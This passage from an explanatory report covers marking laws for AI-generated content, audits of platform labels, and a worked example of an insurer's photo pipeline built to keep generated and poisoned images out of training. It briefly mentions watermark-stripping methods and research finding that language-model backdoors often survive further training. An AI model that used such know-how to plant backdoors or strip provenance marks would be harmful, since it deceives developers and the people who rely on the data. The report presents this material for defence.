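These figures predate most of the legal duties. *AI Watermarking* (2026) still describes marking as limited but growing, and most common for images. The table shows the main rules.

| Place | In force since | Who has to act | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Covered services that generate or distribute content | Visible labels and hidden ones, such as metadata |
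| European Union | 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative systems whose output people use in the EU | Machine-readable marks in text, images, audio and video |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Providers with at least a million monthly users | A public tool that detects the provider's own output |

The EU duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* that generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Violations can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Separately, professional users must visibly label deepfakes, and also AI-written text on matters of public interest if no one has properly reviewed it.

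The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply with the AI Act. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, providers who sign the code should use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They can also keep a log or a fingerprint of each output to recognise copies that have lost their marks. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the code requires several layers because no single technique is sufficient. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods meet the law, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026).

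Even perfect compliance with the EU's marking rules would leave gaps. The EU does not require anyone to mark content made before August 2026, which includes nearly everything in existing archives. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label what they post. Rijsbosch and colleagues read the marking duty as applying to finished systems such as apps, not to the models behind them, so someone who downloads a model and runs it at home may get unmarked pictures. Where compliance is imperfect, a fraudster can also choose a tool that breaks the rules.

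### Marks that disappear on the way

In a 2025 test by *The Washington Post*, recorded in the AI Incident Database, reporters posted a Sora video with content credentials to eight social platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video came from AI.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, has twice audited visible labels on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In October 2025, the platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts with AI images and videos, or about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. In March 2026, Indicator tested more than 200 new items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

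Some of these failures came from incompatible formats. IPTC (2026) found that LinkedIn seemed to read C2PA credentials but not the ordinary metadata field that Meta's generator uses, while Instagram did the reverse. Pinterest checked both, but could not interpret the newer kind of C2PA assertion in Google's files. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both the C2PA credentials and the ordinary metadata field.

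Indicator's audits measure what users see, which may differ from what a crawler can read. Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials for internal purposes without showing a label. A crawler should collect both the file and any label on the page, since either the file's credentials or the label may be missing.

A watermark should survive an upload better than metadata because it is in the picture itself, but editing can still destroy it. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* reports that Reuters tested Meta's detector in July 2026 on 40 images from Meta's generator. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. With so few images, the true miss rate for such crops could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Meta told Reuters that heavy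 cropping could remove the signal and that the tool was still a preview.

Deliberate removal is possible too. Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, a method published in August 2026 that can strip watermarks from AI-generated images.

### Marks that a crawler cannot read

Anyone can check content credentials with free software, such as Google's open-source library Credentio. Most watermarks are harder to check because the company that made them keeps the key or the detection software private. The public detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok recognise only content made or altered with their own company's tools, so a developer would have to send each file to several detectors. These are mainly websites or chatbots for checking individual files, and most limit the file size, so they are impractical for a crawl of a billion pictures.

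In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked at 13 companies with enough traffic for California's law to apply, and found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Among the other six, only one detector recognised every image from its own company's generator. This was less than two weeks after the law took effect, so some companies may have been late to comply.

The laws have therefore made signed metadata the most useful mark for a crawler, provided the crawler finds the original file. Developers would need an agreement with each provider, or a shared detection service, to read watermarks in bulk.

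### What a missing mark is worth

All three conditions fail, but a missing mark could still be weak evidence that an item is genuine. Let p be the synthetic share of a collection and m the share of synthetic items with a mark that the crawler can find. If genuine items never have such a mark, then

P(synthetic | no mark) = p(1 − m) / (1 − pm)

Suppose 10% of a collection is synthetic, 40% of the synthetic items were originally marked, half of those marks survived, and the crawler can read half of the surviving marks. Then the share of synthetic items with a mark the crawler can read is m = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%, and the chance that an unmarked item is synthetic is 9.1%, only slightly below the original 10%. If each of the three rates rose to 90%, m would be about 73% and the chance would fall to 2.9%.

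Removing every marked item from this collection would also reduce its synthetic share from 10% to 9.1%. In Dohmatob and colleagues' regression model, that lowers the error floor by about 17%.

Even the better figure could overstate how much an insurer can trust an unmarked claim. Fraudsters have a reason to avoid marks that customers generating pictures for fun do not. If every fraudster removes the mark or uses a generator that doesn't add one, m is zero for fraudulent pictures, and an unmarked claim is no more trustworthy than it would be without a marking system.

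It is also unsafe to infer that an image is fake because it has a watermark or lacks credentials. SynthID also marks pictures that Google's tools have only altered, so a watermark on a photograph of a real dent may just mean that the customer brightened it. Most genuine photographs have no credentials, so their absence is no evidence of forgery. People already dismiss real recordings as fakes. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate who called an embarrassing video a deepfake, although it showed a large crowd from several camera angles. Such denials will become easier if the public comes to expect credentials on every real recording.

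A pipeline should record the result of a check as "valid", "invalid", "absent" or "not checked", and never treat "absent" as "genuine". It has to run the check on the original file, before resizing or converting it, and keep the signer's name and any assertion that AI was used. Items with a valid AI mark can also serve as known synthetic examples for measuring a detector's sensitivity. They come mainly from large companies' generators, though, so the detector may do worse on fakes from elsewhere.

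## What laws, standards and developers' documents require of data pipelines

Rules on marking generated content apply to companies whose systems produce it, while companies that train on it face other laws and guidance, which rarely mention it directly. A developer therefore has to work out how general duties about data quality, security and record-keeping apply to generated content.

### The AI Act's data rules

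The strictest data rules in the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life or health insurance. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include estimating damage to cars, so the insurer in the running example probably doesn't have to follow these rules. The list also excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, like the bank checks described earlier.

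The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition of the amended text, sets out what providers of high-risk systems must do with their training, validation and testing data. They must consider where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what gaps it has, and whether it could lead to discrimination or endanger health and safety. When they look for bias, they must pay special attention to cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The data must be representative enough for the intended use and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary, which has no legal force, omits that qualification.

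Article 10 does not mention generated content. If the rules applied to the insurer, a generated picture labelled "dent" would be an error wherever the insurer treats the label as evidence that a real car had a dent. A correctly labelled picture of a flat tyre, generated to fill a gap in the data, could be acceptable if it did not distort the share of pictures in each class. In both cases the insurer would need to know where the picture came from, but a provider that knew its sources well could probably comply without running a detector.

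Article 15, on robustness and security, also requires providers to take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. If a system continues to learn in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, examine such feedback loops in both online learning, where a model updates itself during use, and offline learning, where the developer retrains it separately. They also criticise the Act for leaving important terms undefined. The phrase "continue to learn" fits online learning better, although an insurer that retrains once a year on its own archive can reintroduce the same errors. Article 10 partly covers this gap, because its duty to examine bias applies however the developer retrains.

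Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on new data would count as such a change. If it does not, an older hiring model could be retrained on its own output for years without breaking these rules.

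### What a public training summary reveals

A different duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models, including open ones. They must publish a summary of the training content, following the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

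The template has a section on synthetic data, but it covers only some of the ways in which generated content enters a model.

| Generated material | What the provider must report |
|---|---|
| Another model's outputs, made by or for the provider as training data | The type of data and the model that produced it |
| Captions or other metadata that a model added to existing data | Nothing in the synthetic data section |
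| A public synthetic dataset | Its name and a link if it is large, otherwise a general description |
| Generated pages in the provider's own crawl | Nothing specific, only the general details of the crawl |
| Generated documents that the model retrieves in use | Nothing, unless the model also learns from them |

It is unclear whether providers should report rewritten web pages, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, as synthetic. The model trains directly on another model's output, which suggests that they should. But the template excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data, and a provider could describe light rewriting as cleaning.

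The summary also does not show how much of the training data is synthetic. Providers report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They do not have to disclose the mix of sources, so models with 1% and 40% synthetic text could have nearly identical summaries. The European Commission defends this as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. It designed the summary largely to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

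Some of the entries still help outsiders judge contamination. Providers must give the latest date on which they collected data and list the top 10% of scraped domain names by amount of content. Text collected before 2022 can contain only very little generated material. However, the list may leave out many of the small sites where generated text is most common.

### Advice on securing data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance. Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks, including poisoning, and describes defences. One defence is for a dataset's publisher to release a hash of each file, so that anyone who downloads the files later can detect changes. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) reviews metadata, watermarks and detectors and finds none of them sufficient alone. It is mainly about helping people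 recognise generated content, and much less about keeping it out of training data.

In May 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. They advise developers to choose reliable sources, record provenance, check hashes, sign approved versions of a dataset, restrict access, and watch for changes in incoming data. This advice is sensible against tampering with stored files but does less against contamination, because a generated picture that is hashed on arrival will pass every later integrity check.

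*Offensive AI and Deepfake Defence* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) gives more specific advice in a draft design for company security. It recommends using a detector's score to trigger further checks, never as the sole basis for accepting or rejecting an item. The base-rate calculations support this, since most flags can be false when fakes are rare. The draft also recommends that companies demand provenance metadata for insurance claims and other high-stakes submissions. That would be premature for the insurer, because few phones sign photographs, so most honest customers would fail the test.

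### What developers disclose

Open corpora come with detailed accounts of their filtering, but the filters mostly check form and quality. The Dolma 3 filters that Graf and colleagues tested checked length, repetition, language and writing quality. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an English corpus built from 2013 to 2024 web snapshots, including two years of pages published after ChatGPT's release. Its quality filter removes documents that score poorly on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, but a fluent AI-generated page could score well on all four.

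The filter's standards also come from a model, GPT-4o, which labelled 500,000 documents. The developers then trained a smaller model to imitate those labels. In Yi and colleagues' terms, GPT-4o is the verifier, so if its labels favour particular kinds of writing, that can affect the selection of billions of pages.

FineWeb's developers looked for generated text by counting phrases typical of chatbots, such as "as a large language model", and found that these became more common after ChatGPT's release. Models trained on the newer snapshots did no worse, and the developers kept the pages. The Pew study's use of word lists suggests that such counts miss much generated text, but the training comparison doesn't depend on the count.

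NVIDIA clearly discloses how much of its Nemotron-CC corpus is deliberately synthetic. Models generated 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens, or 30%, mainly from existing web pages. NVIDIA calls the other 4.4 trillion tokens "original", meaning that it did not generate them itself. They come from crawls that extend into 2024, so other people's models may have generated some of them.

Closed models usually come with less detail. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's training and safety tests, lists data generated within the company among the training sources. It mentions deduplication and classification as cleaning methods but doesn't specify how much of the data came from models. It also describes a case of contamination in which an early version of the model sometimes repeated details about a fictional company from one of Anthropic's experiments. Researchers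 had published the experiment's model-written transcripts, which then entered the training data.

Anthropic noticed this because the fictional details were distinctive, and ordinary generated text would lack such details. Outsiders can investigate an open corpus, as Zhang and colleagues did when they found a tarpit page in FineWeb, but with a closed model they depend on what the company reports.

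### A record for every photograph

The insurer can combine these duties, advice and experimental findings in its own photo pipeline. It first saves each original file, before any software resizes or converts it, with a record like this one.

| Field | Example | Main reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Customer app, account 5521 | To group evidence and remove a bad source |
| Capture date | 3 May 2026, unsigned | To compare the damage with the start of the policy |
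| Arrival or retrieval date | 4 May 2026 | To compare periods and generators |
| Hash | SHA-256 code of the original | To detect later changes |
| Signature result | Absent, with validator version and date | Because the same file may fail later |
| Detector result | Version 7, score 0.31 | Because thresholds and sensitivity change |
| Generating model | Unknown | To trace a model with an unwanted trait |
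| Parent item | None | To find crops and rewritten copies |
| Author of the label | Model, corrected by an assessor | To keep unchecked output out of training |
| Permitted uses and deletion date | Claim only, until May 2032 | Data protection law |

Earlier experiments and audits support including most of these fields. The insurer needs the generating model's name because a content filter would miss subliminal learning. The capture date is weaker evidence than it looks, because Golaszewski and colleagues were able to alter some fields even in signed files.

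Official advice and cryptography both support using the hash. To find edited copies, the insurer also needs a perceptual fingerprint, which stays similar when the picture changes only slightly.

More ambitiously, the insurer could search for different pictures of the same invented dent. Li and colleagues do something similar for text by comparing documents' meanings. They found groups of hundreds of thousands of pages that shared a template and differed only in details such as a tax rate. But the false positive rate among the most similar documents was still 28%, down from 37.5%, so the insurer should send close matches to a person instead of deleting them.

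### Quarantine and review

The insurer keeps new photographs in quarantine, where staff can use them to settle a claim but the training software cannot access them. A photograph leaves quarantine when a garage's repair record or a physical inspection confirms the damage. Yi and colleagues' theory supports this rule, because both sources should be more accurate than the model. No experiment shows how long the insurer should wait for confirmation, so choosing six months would be a matter of judgement.

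The rule also makes the training set less representative. Owners of old cars may take the money and leave a small dent unrepaired, and their photographs would then never reach the training set. The insurer can correct for this by giving more weight to unrepaired damage confirmed by the random inspections described below.

Suppose 20,000 claims arrive each month and 1% contain fake damage. A detector with 85% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate flags 170 fraudulent claims and 396 honest ones. No customer should lose a claim because of the detector's score alone. The app first asks for a new photograph from a randomly chosen angle, and an assessor sees the car if doubts remain. If each flagged claim takes 15 minutes of staff time, the 566 flags take about 142 hours a month, close to one full-time job.

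Each month, the insurer also inspects 300 randomly chosen claims that the detector did not flag. Over three months, it should find one or two fakes among these 900 claims, or about five if a new generator reduces the detector's sensitivity to 45%. The inspections cost £60 each, which comes to £18,000 a month, or 90p per claim received. They catch almost no fraud directly, but the insurer can use them to check whether the detector still works.

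### Reference sample, test sets and logs

Developers cannot change or train on the protected reference sample of assessors' photographs. The assessors add a separate, dated batch of recent photographs every month so that an update to phone cameras is not mistaken for an increase in fakes. Theory and experiments support keeping such a sample, but only security advice supports restricting who can edit it.

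The main test set contains only photographs of cars that someone has inspected, because generated pictures can make the reported accuracy misleading. A second test set contains fakes, including some from generators whose images are absent from the training data. The insurer should split its data by customer and garage before it assigns pictures to training or testing. Otherwise, different photographs of the same dent could end up in both sets, which would make the model look better than it is.

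Under the strictest rule, damage outlines, cost estimates and claim letters from the system's own logs become training labels only after an assessor has checked them against evidence. The X-ray experiment by He and colleagues supports this rule, because the model-written reports did harm even though the images stayed real. An assessor who only clicks "accept" adds little protection, so the record should show what the assessor looked at.

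The insurer should also keep these letters out of its search index, or at least label them there. A claims assistant could otherwise retrieve an old estimate and treat it as independent support for a new one.

### Removing a source

Suppose the insurer discovers that one garage submitted 600 generated photographs over two years. It can use the source field to find the originals and the parent field to find the crops, brightened copies and model-written descriptions that the pipeline made from them. The insurer also needs a list of the exact items used to train each model version, so that it can identify any version trained on the garage's pictures and withdraw it if necessary.

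The insurer should retrain from a version of the model that predates the first of these pictures. Continuing to train the current model on clean data would be cheaper, but backdoors in language models often survived such training in Hu and colleagues' experiments, though the result may not carry over to a damage model. Further training might well be enough to correct a few mislabelled dents. The extra cost of retraining from the earlier version is easier to justify if the insurer suspects deliberate poisoning.

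The insurer could check whether its records are complete by rehearsing the removal of a source once a year. It would choose a harmless source at random, remove it, retrain the model, and compare the new version with the old one on the main test set. This suggestion is based on ordinary engineering practice, as none of the experiments tested it.

### Cost and privacy

The records cost very little to store. The insurer receives 80,000 photographs a month, four per claim. At 3 megabytes each, the photographs take up 240 gigabytes, and a one-kilobyte record for each adds only 80 megabytes. Most of the cost is staff time for reviews and inspections.

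The amount of computation matters more for a web crawl. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to separate a page's main text from menus and other clutter. Running it on all of Common Crawl's 300 billion pages would have taken too much computation, so they grouped pages with the same layout, ran the model on one page from each group, and turned its output into simple rules for the rest. The model processed only 0.4% of the pages.

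A developer might use the same shortcut to find comment sections, which Graf and colleagues showed can carry planted text into a corpus. The shortcut would not identify who wrote a page, because pages with the same layout can have different authors. To determine authorship, the developer could run the compute-intensive detector only on doubtful pages, as in SynthSentry.

Privacy law limits what records the insurer can keep more than storage space does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, because claim photographs can show people, homes and number plates. Customers send photographs to settle claims, so the insurer needs a legal basis to train a model on them. It must also delete personal data it no longer needs, including crops and copies. Hiding number plates reduces the risk but changes the file, so the insurer has to run the signature check and the detector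 first.

Deletion conflicts with the finding that developers should keep their old real data. The insurer could ask some customers for permission to keep their pictures longer, or photograph damaged cars at its own garages without identifying details. These pictures would give later models a stable supply of real examples, though they would not represent all customers equally well.

### Genuine data that filters discard

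A uniform filter can remove far more good material from some groups than from others. When Li and colleagues applied standard rules for web text, only 32.6% of the documents passed. One rule rejected pages in which too few characters were letters, and so removed mathematics along with garbled text. After they dropped five rules, relaxed three and exempted technical subjects, 87.3% passed. They estimate that the new rules keep 90–95% of high-quality documents.

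Detectors can have the same effect on languages. Suppose 10% of the pages in a corpus of old pages mix English with another language, and the rest are in English. Open Pangram's false positive rates are 28.5% for the mixed pages and 4.5% for the English ones, so deleting every flagged page would reduce the share of mixed pages to 7.7%, even though almost none of the deleted text came from a model.

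The insurer should therefore measure false alarms separately for each language, phone type and kind of damage. This is difficult for small groups. If the detector flags none of 40 genuine statements in a language, its true false positive rate could still be about 7%. Until the insurer has more examples, quarantining flagged items from that group, or giving them less weight in training, is safer than deleting them.

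Checking for discrimination by ethnic origin or disability requires sensitive data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, companies may use such data to find and correct serious biases even in systems that are not high-risk. The use must be strictly necessary, and the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It may not share the data with anyone else, so the insurer would have to run the comparison itself rather than send the data to the detector's vendor. The insurer would also have to delete the data once it had corrected the bias.
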